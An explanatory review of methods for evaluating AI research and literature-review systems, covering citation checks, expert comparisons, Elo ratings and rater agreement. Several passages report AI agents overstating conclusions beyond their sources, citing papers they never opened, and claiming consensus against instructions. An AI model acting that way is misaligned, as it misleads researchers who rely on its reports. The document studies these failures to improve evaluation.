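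The actual figures were lower. Lacuna's agent had a precision of 34% and a recall of 2.8%, with 99 matches to the experts' references over the 25 reports. GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent, had 72 matches and LangChain's Open Deep Research had 13, but an AI judge rated the quality of LangChain's reports 7.4 out of 10 and GPT-Researcher's 5.2. The judge's rubric covered comprehensiveness, insight, readability and following instructions, so a report can score well while using almost none of the papers that experts relied on. Weiss and colleagues built the winning system and chose the comparison, but that doesn't affect the gap between GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research.

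Evaluators should ask for a survey-length bibliography when the system's job is to write a survey. For a short report, they should compare the papers it cites with the dozen that an expert would put first.

### Checking claims against their sources

A system can find the right papers and still misreport them. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, set out the definitions that most later work uses. A check along their lines has five steps:

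1. Split the text into claims, usually one per sentence.
2. Match each claim with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage may cover several sentences.
3. Open the cited sources and find the relevant passages. Hirsch and colleagues told their annotators to search for paraphrases, because the system may have reworded what it read.
4. Decide whether the sources together support everything in the claim.
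5. Decide whether each citation contributes to that support.

Step 4 is easy to do carelessly. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which describes a way of training research agents, gives the example of a company that "launched in 2024 and raised $10 million". If the only source mentions just the launch, the funding claim has no support, so the checker should check each fact separately.

Steps 4 and 5 supply the counts for citation recall and citation precision:

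- Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims
- Citation precision = citations that help to support their claim ÷ all citations

Gao and colleagues count a citation towards precision only if the claim has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the claim alone and the other citations are enough without it. A made-up text about a new model shows how much the two measures can differ.

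| Claim | Sources cited | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model came out in March and scored 61% on a coding test. | A release note with the date; a leaderboard with the score | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Its developers trained it on public code. | A technical report that confirms this; a news story about the company's funding | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Most professional programmers now prefer it. | None | No | None to count |
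| It costs less to run than its rivals. | None | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. The uncited claims lower recall but don't affect precision. A system could therefore raise its precision by citing only its safest claims, leaving the reader no way to check the rest.

Without the rule for claims that need two sources, a checker would judge each citation alone, the release note and the leaderboard would both fail, and precision in the example would drop from 75% to 25%. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored each citation alone, testing whether the link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the share that supported the facts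 ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

More searching seemed to make the models less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the factual score of GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17%, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 80% to 58%. They attribute this to information overload, but part of the drop may come from the scoring. An agent that reads more sources can write more sentences that combine them, and a check against one source at a time fails those sentences even when they are right. The checker also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any the model had not meant it to cover.

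This is one reason not to compare citation scores across studies. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes much higher figures from another benchmark, 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. AutoSurvey's citation recall was about 82% in its developers' test but 51% to 54% in *DeepSurvey-Bench*, which used different models, topics and checking software.

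In *DeepSurvey-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues also had people check 400 claims, ten drawn at random from each of 40 AI-written surveys. Two doctoral students and an experienced researcher compared each claim with the papers cited for it, decided by majority vote, and then discussed the cases where they had disagreed. They found that 376 claims (94%) were factually correct and 364 (91%) were directly supported by their citations. For 372 (93%), the cited papers existed, the survey gave the right bibliographic details, and the papers contained the findings attributed to them.

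The 40 audited surveys had already scored highly for academic value, and each sampled claim came with citations, so uncited claims couldn't lower the result. This may partly explain why the results look far better than the automatic scores for the same three survey-writing systems, where citation recall was 51% to 55%. The audit shows that the cited claims in the best surveys from GPT-4o and other older models were mostly sound. Even at 91%, a survey with 200 cited claims would contain about 18 that the sources don't directly support, and a reader wouldn't know which ones.

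Human checkers make mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid claims whose correct answers were already known among them. Four in five of the hidden claims had a planted error. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. They reached 90.9% after four rounds of comparing their verdicts with an AI checker's verdict and evidence. Some of that gain may come from looking at the claims again, but the result still suggests that an evaluator with a limited budget should give experts evidence to review instead of a bare list of claims.

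Huang and colleagues also object to checking only the cited source, because a claim that faithfully repeats a disputed or cherry-picked source will pass.

### A test on 102 articles about the weather

Catching that kind of error takes someone who knows the whole literature. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) concerns the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe, and Schultz had led a published review of that subject. The review covered 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Four were specifically about the plume, 14 used it as an important part of their argument, and 84 mentioned it only in passing. A central finding was that authors use the term for two different things, a layer of dry air and the wider weather pattern around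 it.

The tests covered four stages of writing a review. The AI tools were versions from July and August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on entry-level paid plans. Each tool ran once per task, so small differences between tools mean little.

Five tools searched for every article that contains the phrase. Of the 102 on the list, OpenAI's coding agent Codex named 42, ChatGPT Deep Research 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 15, and Claude's web interface 7. Together they found 57. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. The other four tools reported only articles on the list, but their coverage ranged from 7% to 41%. No tool found more than 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume in any depth.

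Al Kalbani and colleagues then logged the two coding agents into a university library and ran the search again. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. In the first search, the American Meteorological Society's website had blocked Claude Code's automated requests but allowed Codex's, even though most of the site's articles are free to read. The first scores alone would therefore have made Claude Code seem much worse at searching than it was. Logging in also got the agents past blocks like this one, so the test can't separate the benefit of the subscriptions from the benefit of avoiding the blocks.

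Other obstacles were unrelated to payment. Web of Science, a large index of journals, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar returned 183. Older articles in the journal *Weather* exist online only as scanned images, so a text search can't find words in them. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. An index of abstracts will also miss AI research results that appear only in the body of a paper.

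**Interpreting.** Next, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads) each received all 102 articles and had to fill in a database with one row per article. Each row had to include how the article used the term and a supporting quotation.

Codex, NotebookLM and Claude all correctly identified the 18 substantial articles. But Codex also classed 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude 40%. Only 21% of the articles Codex called substantial actually were, which is barely better than the 18% precision it would have had by calling all 102 articles substantial.

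However, all 100 of Codex's quotations appeared word for word on the page it gave. All 101 of Claude's were real too, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of its 101, and more than half of the rest weren't on the page it gave. Checking quotations alone would not have revealed that Codex's database badly misjudged what most of the articles were about. A synthesis built on that database could describe 84 substantial studies when there are only 18.

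**Synthesising.** The same three tools then wrote a critical synthesis on ten themes, with a source and page for every claim. Their instructions were not to call anything a consensus unless the articles showed one. Two of the study's authors rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A was Schultz, and Reviewer B was a storm researcher who had not worked on the original review.

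| Tool | Words | Articles cited | Of the 18 substantial articles | Accuracy (A, B) | Insight (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 41 | 16 | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.4, 2.3 |
| Codex | 3,919 | 27 | 13 | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 7,480 | 79 | 18 | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the tools reported the literature without synthesising it. This conclusion fits Reviewer B's scores better than Reviewer A's, because Reviewer A gave Claude 4.2 for insight, almost the same as for accuracy. Claude was also the only tool to cite all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 77% of the whole collection, so its full coverage is weak evidence that it could tell which articles were substantial.

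The reviewers found errors that comparing claims with the cited pages would not reveal. All three tools were overconfident when asked where the literature agrees, and NotebookLM reported an "absolute consensus" despite its instructions. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, repeating a mistake found in several of the articles. The 1968 paper that first described the mechanism has warm, dry air lying above a moist layer. Claim checkers also can't detect omissions, such as all three tools' failure to recognise that Spain lies on the path of air coming from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume comes from.

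One of NotebookLM's two direct quotations was a real sentence, but it came from a referee's comments on the manuscript, not from the article NotebookLM cited.

**Proposing.** The last theme was what research is still missing. NotebookLM listed four gaps and presented them all as already named in the articles. Codex worked out its own by comparing articles. Claude gave both kinds and labelled each. Several of Codex's and Claude's ideas resemble the published review's recommendations, such as settling on a definition, calculating the path of the air across many events and studying plumes that produced no storms. All three tools also drifted into subjects wider than the plume.

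This was the tools' most impressive stage, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The review had been public for more than a year, so the models may have seen it in training. The prompt's themes also pointed to some of the problems the review had raised, and one of the two judges was its lead author.

### Conclusions that go further than their sources

Overstated agreement also appears in reports about AI research. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how often this happens. The paper calls a claim "smoothed" if the sources support part of it but the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

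In one of their examples, a report concluded that building images from tokens, much as a language model builds text from words, looks more promising than a design based on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. It cited the paper for Emu3, a model that works with tokens. In that paper, human raters preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, so the citation passes the check. But Emu3 also scored lower than that model on an automatic test in the same paper, and the report's conclusion doesn't account for this.

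To catch such cases, Singha Roy and colleagues search everything the report cites twice for each main conclusion, once for evidence that supports it and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. An AI judge then compares the two sets of evidence point by point and scores the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially overstated.

On ResearcherBench, the set of questions from AI researchers, GPT-5.6 Sol overstated 27% of its conclusions to that degree, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are probably too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags in a sample. The ranking may be more reliable than the percentages, and even after adjusting the rates well downward, the problem is common in systems from the second half of 2026.

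The overstatements took three forms. Some claims combined results that nobody had tested together. For example, one report stated that three ways of cutting a model's running costs would keep it fast at any size, though each had worked only in separate settings. Other claims generalised a finding from one set-up to all set-ups. The rest presented an open question as settled, such as one report's claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces.

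One likely cause is that the agents hadn't read most of what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents in its reference lists and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was typically a snippet of under 600 characters, too short to include many of a paper's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced overstatement much less.

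Evaluators can test for overstatement by searching the sources for evidence against each conclusion as well as for it. They can test for the passing-mention error by having an expert label how much each paper has to contribute, as Schultz's team did. Insight is harder to test for, and guarding against overstatement may reduce it. Al Kalbani and colleagues think their prompt partly caused the dull syntheses, because its rules penalised unsupported statements and none rewarded a justified interpretation.

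A repaired claim from Singha Roy and colleagues' study shows that a more accurate claim isn't always more useful. The question was how an AI system can keep learning without losing what it already knows. Claude Sonnet 5 or Luna (the example doesn't identify which) first advised protecting old knowledge softly and never freezing it permanently. This scored 4, where 1 is best, because the sources include methods that freeze it successfully. With the documents and instructions, the claim became a list of hard and soft ways to protect old knowledge, and it scored 1. The list is more accurate, but it wouldn't help a researcher decide which method to try.

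## Comparing AI syntheses with expert-written ones

To compare AI syntheses with expert-written ones, evaluators usually show a reader two texts on the same question and ask which is better. This pairwise comparison measures relative quality, which checking a synthesis against its sources does not. Two studies have compared AI-written and expert-written texts this way, with opposite results. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that scientists preferred answers from one version of OpenScholar to answers by other scientists 70% of the time. But *LitReview Arena* (2026), by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, found that AI drafts on AI topics won only 23.0% of their decisive matches against human drafts.

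Rating AI-written surveys on their own is simpler than comparing them with expert-written ones, but it doesn't show which are better. *SurveyWeave* (2026) reports that three AI researchers rated 25 surveys written by its system and gave them an average of 4.28 out of 5. The raters saw no human-written surveys, so an expert's survey might have scored lower or higher on the same scale. A score of 4 also meant that the survey mostly summarised papers "without much insight", so the average is less favourable than it looks.

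### Running a blind comparison

Readers have to know the subject well enough to notice when an important paper is missing. Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers, asked about their research areas, publications and most familiar papers, and gave them only topics that matched. In the *OpenScholar* preprint, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) also sensibly bar people from judging answers to questions they wrote.

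Readers also shouldn't know which text the AI wrote, and removing the names may not be enough to hide it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) lists other features that can sway a reader, such as length, rich formatting, the number of citations, the order of the texts and first impressions. Its protocol randomises the order of each pair and requires readers to finish both reports before comparing them. It seems to rely on warnings for length, formatting and citation counts, but readers who have been warned can still notice these differences.

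Evaluators can help hide which text the AI wrote by giving both texts the same layout and citation style and asking for similar lengths. They should keep the headings and tables that organise the argument, because readers are partly judging the organisation. At the end, evaluators can ask each reader to guess which text the AI wrote. If most readers guess correctly, the comparison wasn't blind, and their votes may partly reflect what they think of AI.

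Readers need to finish both texts because AI-written reviews can seem better at first than they are. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), a model chose the papers and wrote the review by itself. The review seemed competent at first, but it discussed the papers so generally that readers had little way to trace its claims back to them.

Readers also need more than two options. Zhao and colleagues allowed four: A, B, tie and "both bad". Without "both bad", a comparison between two useless drafts would still produce a winner. The extra options make the results harder to summarise. Suppose 100 votes split into 40 for the AI text, 30 for the expert's, 20 ties and 10 for "both bad". The AI text won 40% of all comparisons but 57% of the decisive ones (40 out of 70), and either figure could accurately be reported as its win rate.

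A single vote doesn't show why a text won, so Zhao and colleagues asked for five:

- **Literature coverage:** which draft cites a more complete set of relevant papers?
- **Claim support:** which draft's citations better support its main claims?
- **Structure:** which draft better organises earlier work into categories or comparisons?
- **Research suggestions:** which draft better identifies important gaps that aren't obvious?
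- **Overall utility:** which draft would a researcher rather start from?

One reader compared two drafts on how to measure the accuracy of medical image analysis and preferred draft A on everything except structure. Draft B organised the measures more clearly, but draft A covered more of them and explained the clinical risks of choosing unsuitable ones. The overall vote alone would not have shown B's developers that their draft was better organised. Other studies rate different qualities. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026), for example, evaluates whether a survey helps readers understand the topic quickly and find the important papers.

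### OpenScholar against scientists with an hour

OpenScholar appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, known as Ai2, built it to answer scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. Asai and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A search model finds the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question, each about 250 words long. The system adds abstracts and papers from an academic search engine and a web search.
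2. Another model reads the question alongside each passage and ranks the passages by relevance, with some weight for how often other papers have cited the source. No paper can supply more than three passages.
3. A language model writes a draft from the best passages, then writes up to three comments on its own draft, such as that it covers only one kind of experiment.
4. The model revises the draft for each comment in turn, and searches again if the comment points to missing material.
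5. It checks that claims which need a source have one, and adds citations where they are missing.

The team compared human answers with answers from two versions of OpenScholar. One ran on a small open model the team had trained for this job, and the other ran on GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI.

Twelve doctoral students and postdocs wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and answered them with citations. They could use ordinary search engines but no AI systems, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer. Sixteen scientists, including those twelve, then compared the human answers with AI answers. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar's small model 51% of the time and those from its GPT-4o version 70% of the time. When GPT-4o worked without OpenScholar's search, they preferred its answers only 32% of the time.

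The preprint has the same win rates and also reports the ties. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| System | AI answer preferred | Tie | Human answer preferred | AI share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% |

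So the 51% wasn't an even split. Readers preferred the human answer to the small model's in only 37% of comparisons.

Coverage seems to have been the main reason for readers' preferences. The small model's answers scored lower than the human ones for organisation and relevance but clearly higher for coverage, and readers chose them over the human answers more often than the reverse. GPT-4o on its own produced answers that were better organised than the human ones but had slightly worse coverage, and readers usually preferred the human answers. Asai and colleagues also examined 59 written explanations from readers, in which coverage was the most common deciding factor (29%) and citations the least common (9%).

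Readers may not have had time to look at citations, since they spent about five minutes on each comparison. The human answers averaged 424 words, while one version of OpenScholar averaged 706 and the other 1,447, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). Five minutes is about enough to read a human answer and the shorter OpenScholar answer once, but too little to read the longer pair properly, let alone open a cited paper. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have concentrated on the overall quality of the writing instead of checking the facts. In their separate citation checks, OpenScholar was about as accurate as the human experts, which is somewhat reassuring.

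The study's best-known finding is that GPT-4o, working alone, invented 78% to 90% of its citations. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, because Hell and colleagues found a rate of about 3% for systems from mid-2025.

### LitReview Arena

LitReview Arena tests systems on writing literature reviews, which are much longer than an answer to one question. Zhao and colleagues drew the topics from a pool of more than 3,000 AI surveys from 2022 to 2025, each with over 50 citations. They reduced each selected survey to a topic phrase and asked every system to review the literature on it. GPT-5.2 and three deep research products (Sonar, Qwen and OpenAI) worked as agents. Five language models worked without agentic search: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 235B.

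The 105 researchers made about 3,000 judgments, voting on all five qualities each time. They could look up papers while deciding. In matches between an AI draft and a human draft, the AI draft won 208 of the 904 decisive votes on overall utility. Human drafts were also rated highest on each of the other four qualities.

Agents did better on average than language models alone, but used about 15 times as many tokens. Systems that used more tokens weren't always rated higher, though. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating of any AI system and used about 38,000 tokens per review, while Sonar Deep Research used the most, 322,000, and came second. OpenAI Deep Research used 59,000 and was rated well below Claude Opus 4.5, which used 5,500.

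### What the ratings predict

Not every system meets every other system equally often, so Zhao and colleagues converted the votes into Elo ratings. These come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win:

- Predicted win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)), where the gap is the opponent's rating minus one's own

For overall utility, human drafts have a rating of 1668.8 and GPT-5.2 has 1449.1. The calculation for GPT-5.2 goes like this:

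- The gap is 1668.8 − 1449.1 = 219.7 points.
- Dividing by 400 gives 0.549, and 10 to the power of 0.549 is about 3.54.
- The predicted win rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 3.54), or about 22%.

The human draft should win about three and a half times for each win by GPT-5.2. This prediction depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to both would not change it. The 22% is a predicted score that counts a tie as half a win for each side, so it is not strictly a share of decisive wins.

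Zhao and colleagues describe two ways of calculating ratings. One starts every system at 1500 points and updates the ratings after each match, so the order of the matches affects the result. The other, the Bradley–Terry model, finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. The ten published overall ratings average 1000, so they probably come from Bradley–Terry. The match-by-match method would have kept the average at 1500, because one system gains exactly what the other loses.

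The 23.0% of matches that AI drafts actually won most likely pools all nine systems and isn't GPT-5.2's record alone, even though it is very close to the predicted 22%. The paper's wording is ambiguous. Its abstract attributes the 23.0% to "the strongest current systems", but its list of contributions attributes it to "non-human systems", and the results section gives the count of 208 out of 904 for "models and agents".

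However, the ratings are inconsistent with all nine systems having played the human drafts equally often. They predict that Sonar Deep Research would beat a human draft about 10% of the time, and each of the other seven systems less than 5% of the time. With equal play, AI drafts should have won only about 5% of the matches. Either GPT-5.2 played in nearly all of the 904 matches, or the ratings exaggerate the differences between the systems. In the second case, GPT-5.2's real win rate was probably above 23%, because weaker systems would have lowered the pooled figure.

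The same formula gives a prediction for each quality.

| Quality | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Gap | Predicted win rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 1787.4 | 1632.8 | 154.6 | 29% |
| Claim support | 1565.6 | 1536.5 | 29.1 | 46% |
| Structure | 1502.5 | 1322.4 | 180.1 | 26% |
| Research suggestions | 1521.5 | 1272.7 | 248.8 | 19% |
| Overall utility | 1668.8 | 1449.1 | 219.7 | 22% |

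GPT-5.2 nearly matched the human drafts on claim support. Of the four specific qualities, it fell furthest behind on structure and research suggestions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI systems now fall short mainly in organising a field and identifying its gaps, rather than in covering it.

That conclusion holds for GPT-5.2 but not for the other eight systems, all of which trailed the human drafts most on coverage. The four agents, including GPT-5.2, were on average 649 points behind on coverage and 361 behind on both structure and research suggestions. Systems may improve at coverage first, and GPT-5.2 may have got further than the others, but one system is weak evidence for this.

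Zhao and colleagues also argue that structure matters most to readers, because the ranking by structure has a correlation of 0.99 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.90 for coverage. With only ten entries, a few systems changing position can account for that difference. Grok 4, for example, came fifth for coverage and eighth overall.

A smaller test in biology supports their view better. There the agents trailed by 536 points on structure and 485 on research suggestions, but by only 246 on coverage and 130 on claim support.

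Two systems built for writing literature reviews came much closer to the human drafts on a subset of the topics. LangChain's Open Deep Research was rated 1832.5 overall and SurveyForge 1805.7, against 1912.2 for the human drafts. These ratings imply that Open Deep Research would win about 39% of the time and SurveyForge 35%. On structure, Open Deep Research was only 12 points behind, which implies that it would win nearly half the time. The 23.0% therefore understates what specialised software could do even with the models of that time.

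### A newer result in favour of AI surveys

*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that writes full surveys. The system reads papers in full, groups them, compares the papers in each group, and searches the accompanying code for details the papers leave out. In a blind test, experts preferred its surveys to human-written ones 83.3% of the time overall and every time for depth. On writing quality, its surveys won 12 of 24 judgments, with two ties.

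If the overall figure also comes from 24 judgments, it means 20 wins. That is too many to put down to luck if the judgments are independent, but they may not be, since several could concern the same survey. The system's developers also ran the test. In their automatic check of DeepSurvey's citations, recall was 63% and precision 57%, which means that more than a third of the claims in the surveys experts preferred lacked full support by that measure.

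Yang and colleagues also compared the surveys without human readers. They gave an AI coding agent one survey as its only literature and asked it to improve a method for solving physics equations with neural networks. Across four equations, the average error was 0.015 with the DeepSurvey survey, 0.065 with a human-written one and 0.129 with no survey. Nearly all of this advantage comes from one equation, which describes a wave. On the other three, the average error was slightly lower with no survey (0.0165) than with the DeepSurvey one (0.0173). The agent found no technique dedicated to the wave equation and invented one. The survey may have helped it do so, but this is weak evidence that AI surveys are better research tools than human ones.

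None of these comparisons covers the strongest recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models. The OpenScholar study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the newest systems in LitReview Arena's main ranking were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSurvey wrote with MiMo-V2.5, an open model from Xiaomi. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes two successors to its OpenScholar system, one that writes reports inside a product called Asta and another, DR Tulu, that searches over many steps.

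### Why the results point in opposite directions

Better AI systems can't explain why OpenScholar won and LitReview Arena's systems lost, because the systems that lost were newer. Access to search explains part of the difference, since five of LitReview Arena's nine systems were language models without search, and GPT-4o without search also lost to the scientists. But the two studies must also differ in something besides their AI systems, because a large gap remains between the models without search. GPT-4o won 37% of its decisive votes against the scientists' answers, while Claude Opus 4.5, a much later and stronger model, has a predicted win rate of about 4% against LitReview Arena's human drafts.

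Subject matter isn't a good explanation either. OpenScholar's questions covered three sciences and LitReview Arena's main test covered only AI, but the agents trailed by even more in LitReview Arena's biology test.

The task did change from answering one question to writing a survey. An answer mainly needs the right papers and findings, which a system with a large database can supply in seconds. A survey also needs a plan for the whole field, and errors in the plan affect every section. This fits GPT-5.2's weak scores for structure and research suggestions, but not DeepSurvey's win or the near tie on structure between Open Deep Research and the human drafts. Survey writing is probably harder for AI systems than answering questions, but these results suggest that specialised software can make up much of the difference.

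The two studies also asked readers different questions. OpenScholar asked which answer was better, while LitReview Arena asked which draft they would rather use as a starting point. A reader might judge a smooth summary better but still prefer to start from a rougher draft that includes the right papers. Asking the same readers both questions about the same pair of texts would show how much the choice of question affects the results.

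### The effect of length

Length could explain this result, because OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the scientists'. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), AI judges picked the longer of two summaries about 74% of the time, and the paper cites earlier work in which people also rated longer summaries more highly. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer and tended to do worse on measures of safety.

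But a longer text may also be better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the higher-quality text was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human readers picked it 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing the longer text, but when they did pick it, the reason could have been its length or its quality. Twelve of the readers later judged some of the pairs again with the lengths reversed. This didn't separate length from quality either, probably because adding words to a text also adds content.

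Asai and colleagues tested the effect of length by having GPT-4o shorten 50 answers from the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar to about 333 words on average. Readers preferred the shortened answers to the human ones, or called it a tie, in 75% of comparisons, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length alone probably doesn't explain OpenScholar's win, although with only 50 questions the true effect of shortening could easily be ten points in either direction.

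This test controls for word count but not for how much the system had found. A 333-word summary of a long answer can include more findings than 333 words written from scratch. That is an advantage for readers, so I wouldn't count it as bias.

With surveys, length may favour the human text instead. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) limited each section to between 500 and 800 words, and its AI surveys were about a third shorter than the human ones. In LitReview Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 5,500 tokens per review, enough for a draft of roughly 4,000 words at most, and published surveys are often much longer. If the human drafts were that long, readers who prefer longer texts would have favoured them. However, Zhao and colleagues report that longer drafts didn't automatically score higher for structure or research suggestions.

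Scoring each text separately may reduce the effect of length. In *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written expert reports, the scores of 800 reports on five qualities were almost unrelated to their length. Evaluators who keep pairwise voting can set a word limit for both writers, or report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length.

### Who wrote the human text

The most likely explanation is how the human answers were written. OpenScholar's answers were compared with those of doctoral students and postdocs who spent just under an hour on each answer, couldn't use AI, and received about $35 to $40 each on average. They knew their fields, but an hour is not long to search a literature, read several papers and write 400 words with citations. Beating them shows that OpenScholar can replace a quick answer from a knowledgeable colleague, but not that it can match what the same person would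 write for publication.

Zhao and colleagues describe LitReview Arena's human drafts as expert-written but don't say who wrote them, how long the writing took or how long the drafts were. The topics came from published surveys, so the drafts may be those surveys or parts of them. If so, the AI drafts were compared with months of work by several authors, often improved by peer review. The topic phrase would also have suited the human draft perfectly, because both came from the same survey. And a specialist might recognise a survey with hundreds of citations, in which case hiding the authors' names would achieve little.

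DeepSurvey's result is the main evidence against this explanation, because the human-written texts it was compared with were also surveys. Some of its win could be due to the age of those surveys. An AI system writing in 2026 can discuss papers from 2025 that a 2023 survey can't, and a reader who knows the field would notice. But LitReview Arena's systems lost even though they would have had the same advantage over older surveys.

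Evaluators could test the explanation by giving some experts an hour and others a week to write on the same topic, with the same word limit and cut-off date for sources. The same readers would then compare each text with the same AI draft. If the draft beat the one-hour texts but lost to the one-week texts, the results of OpenScholar and LitReview Arena would no longer conflict.

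## How far experts agree, and which experts to ask

If two qualified readers often choose different texts, a system's score depends partly on who read its report. Inter-rater agreement, or how often two people judging the same texts reach the same verdict, therefore limits what any score can show. In the 2026 study *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, two experts rated AI-written analyses of lung cancer data. Agents with added "skills" for the task scored 0.39 points higher than agents without them, but the two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average. A large enough sample can reveal a difference smaller than the disagreement between raters, but this sample was small, and the paper presents its result as exploratory.

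### Five annotators and 600 pairs

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined agreement on AI-written research reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They work at Ai2 and wanted to know how well the automatic scores in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer science questions, match expert opinion. In that benchmark an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores and averages them:

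- **Answer recall:** how many of the points on a rubric does the report include?
- **Answer relevance:** what share of its paragraphs address the question?
- **Citation precision and citation recall:** do the sources support the claims?

Hwang and colleagues hired five annotators through the freelancing site Upwork at about $31 an hour. Four had PhDs and one a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an annotator read reports from three of six systems and awarded them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave three pairwise comparisons.

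| Setting | Where the questions came from | Questions | Pairs | Time per three-way comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The benchmark, assigned at random | 200 | 600 | 45–50 minutes |
| Near-expert | The benchmark, with annotators picking those closest to their field | 20 | 60 | 90 minutes |
| Deep-expert | The annotators, writing about topics they knew intimately | 25 | 75 | 90 minutes |

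The last two settings took longer because annotators also judged the qualities behind the four scores before ranking the reports.

In the random setting, two annotators read every set of reports, and they reached the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The reading comes to more than 300 hours and costs roughly $10,000 at the average wage.

### What the figure leaves out

The 55.0% figure counts a pair as a disagreement when one reader calls a tie and the other has a preference, and other rules would give very different figures. Suppose two readers compare ten pairs. They choose the same winner in four, both call a tie in one, and choose opposite winners in two. In the other three, one reader calls a tie and the other has a preference.

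| Rule for a tie against a preference | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as disagreement | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |
| Give half credit | (5 + 1.5) ÷ 10 | 65% |
| Give full credit | (5 + 3) ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Leave out every pair with a tie | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |

Hwang and colleagues report that their own agreement figure rises from 55.0% to 82.9% with half credit for pairs where one annotator chose a winner and the other a tie. This can't be right as described. Even if all the remaining 45% of pairs were of this kind, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The 82.9% is consistent with full credit. If they calculated it that way, the annotators chose opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs, and in another 28% one annotator saw a difference where the other saw none. Contradiction between experts would then be a smaller problem than "55% agreement" suggests.

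Agreement also depends on how different the texts are. Hwang and colleagues found that annotators agreed on 73.1% of pairs when comparing the highest- and lowest-ranked systems, but on 55.3% when comparing the two best, both from Ai2. A study can therefore get higher agreement just by including a bad system.

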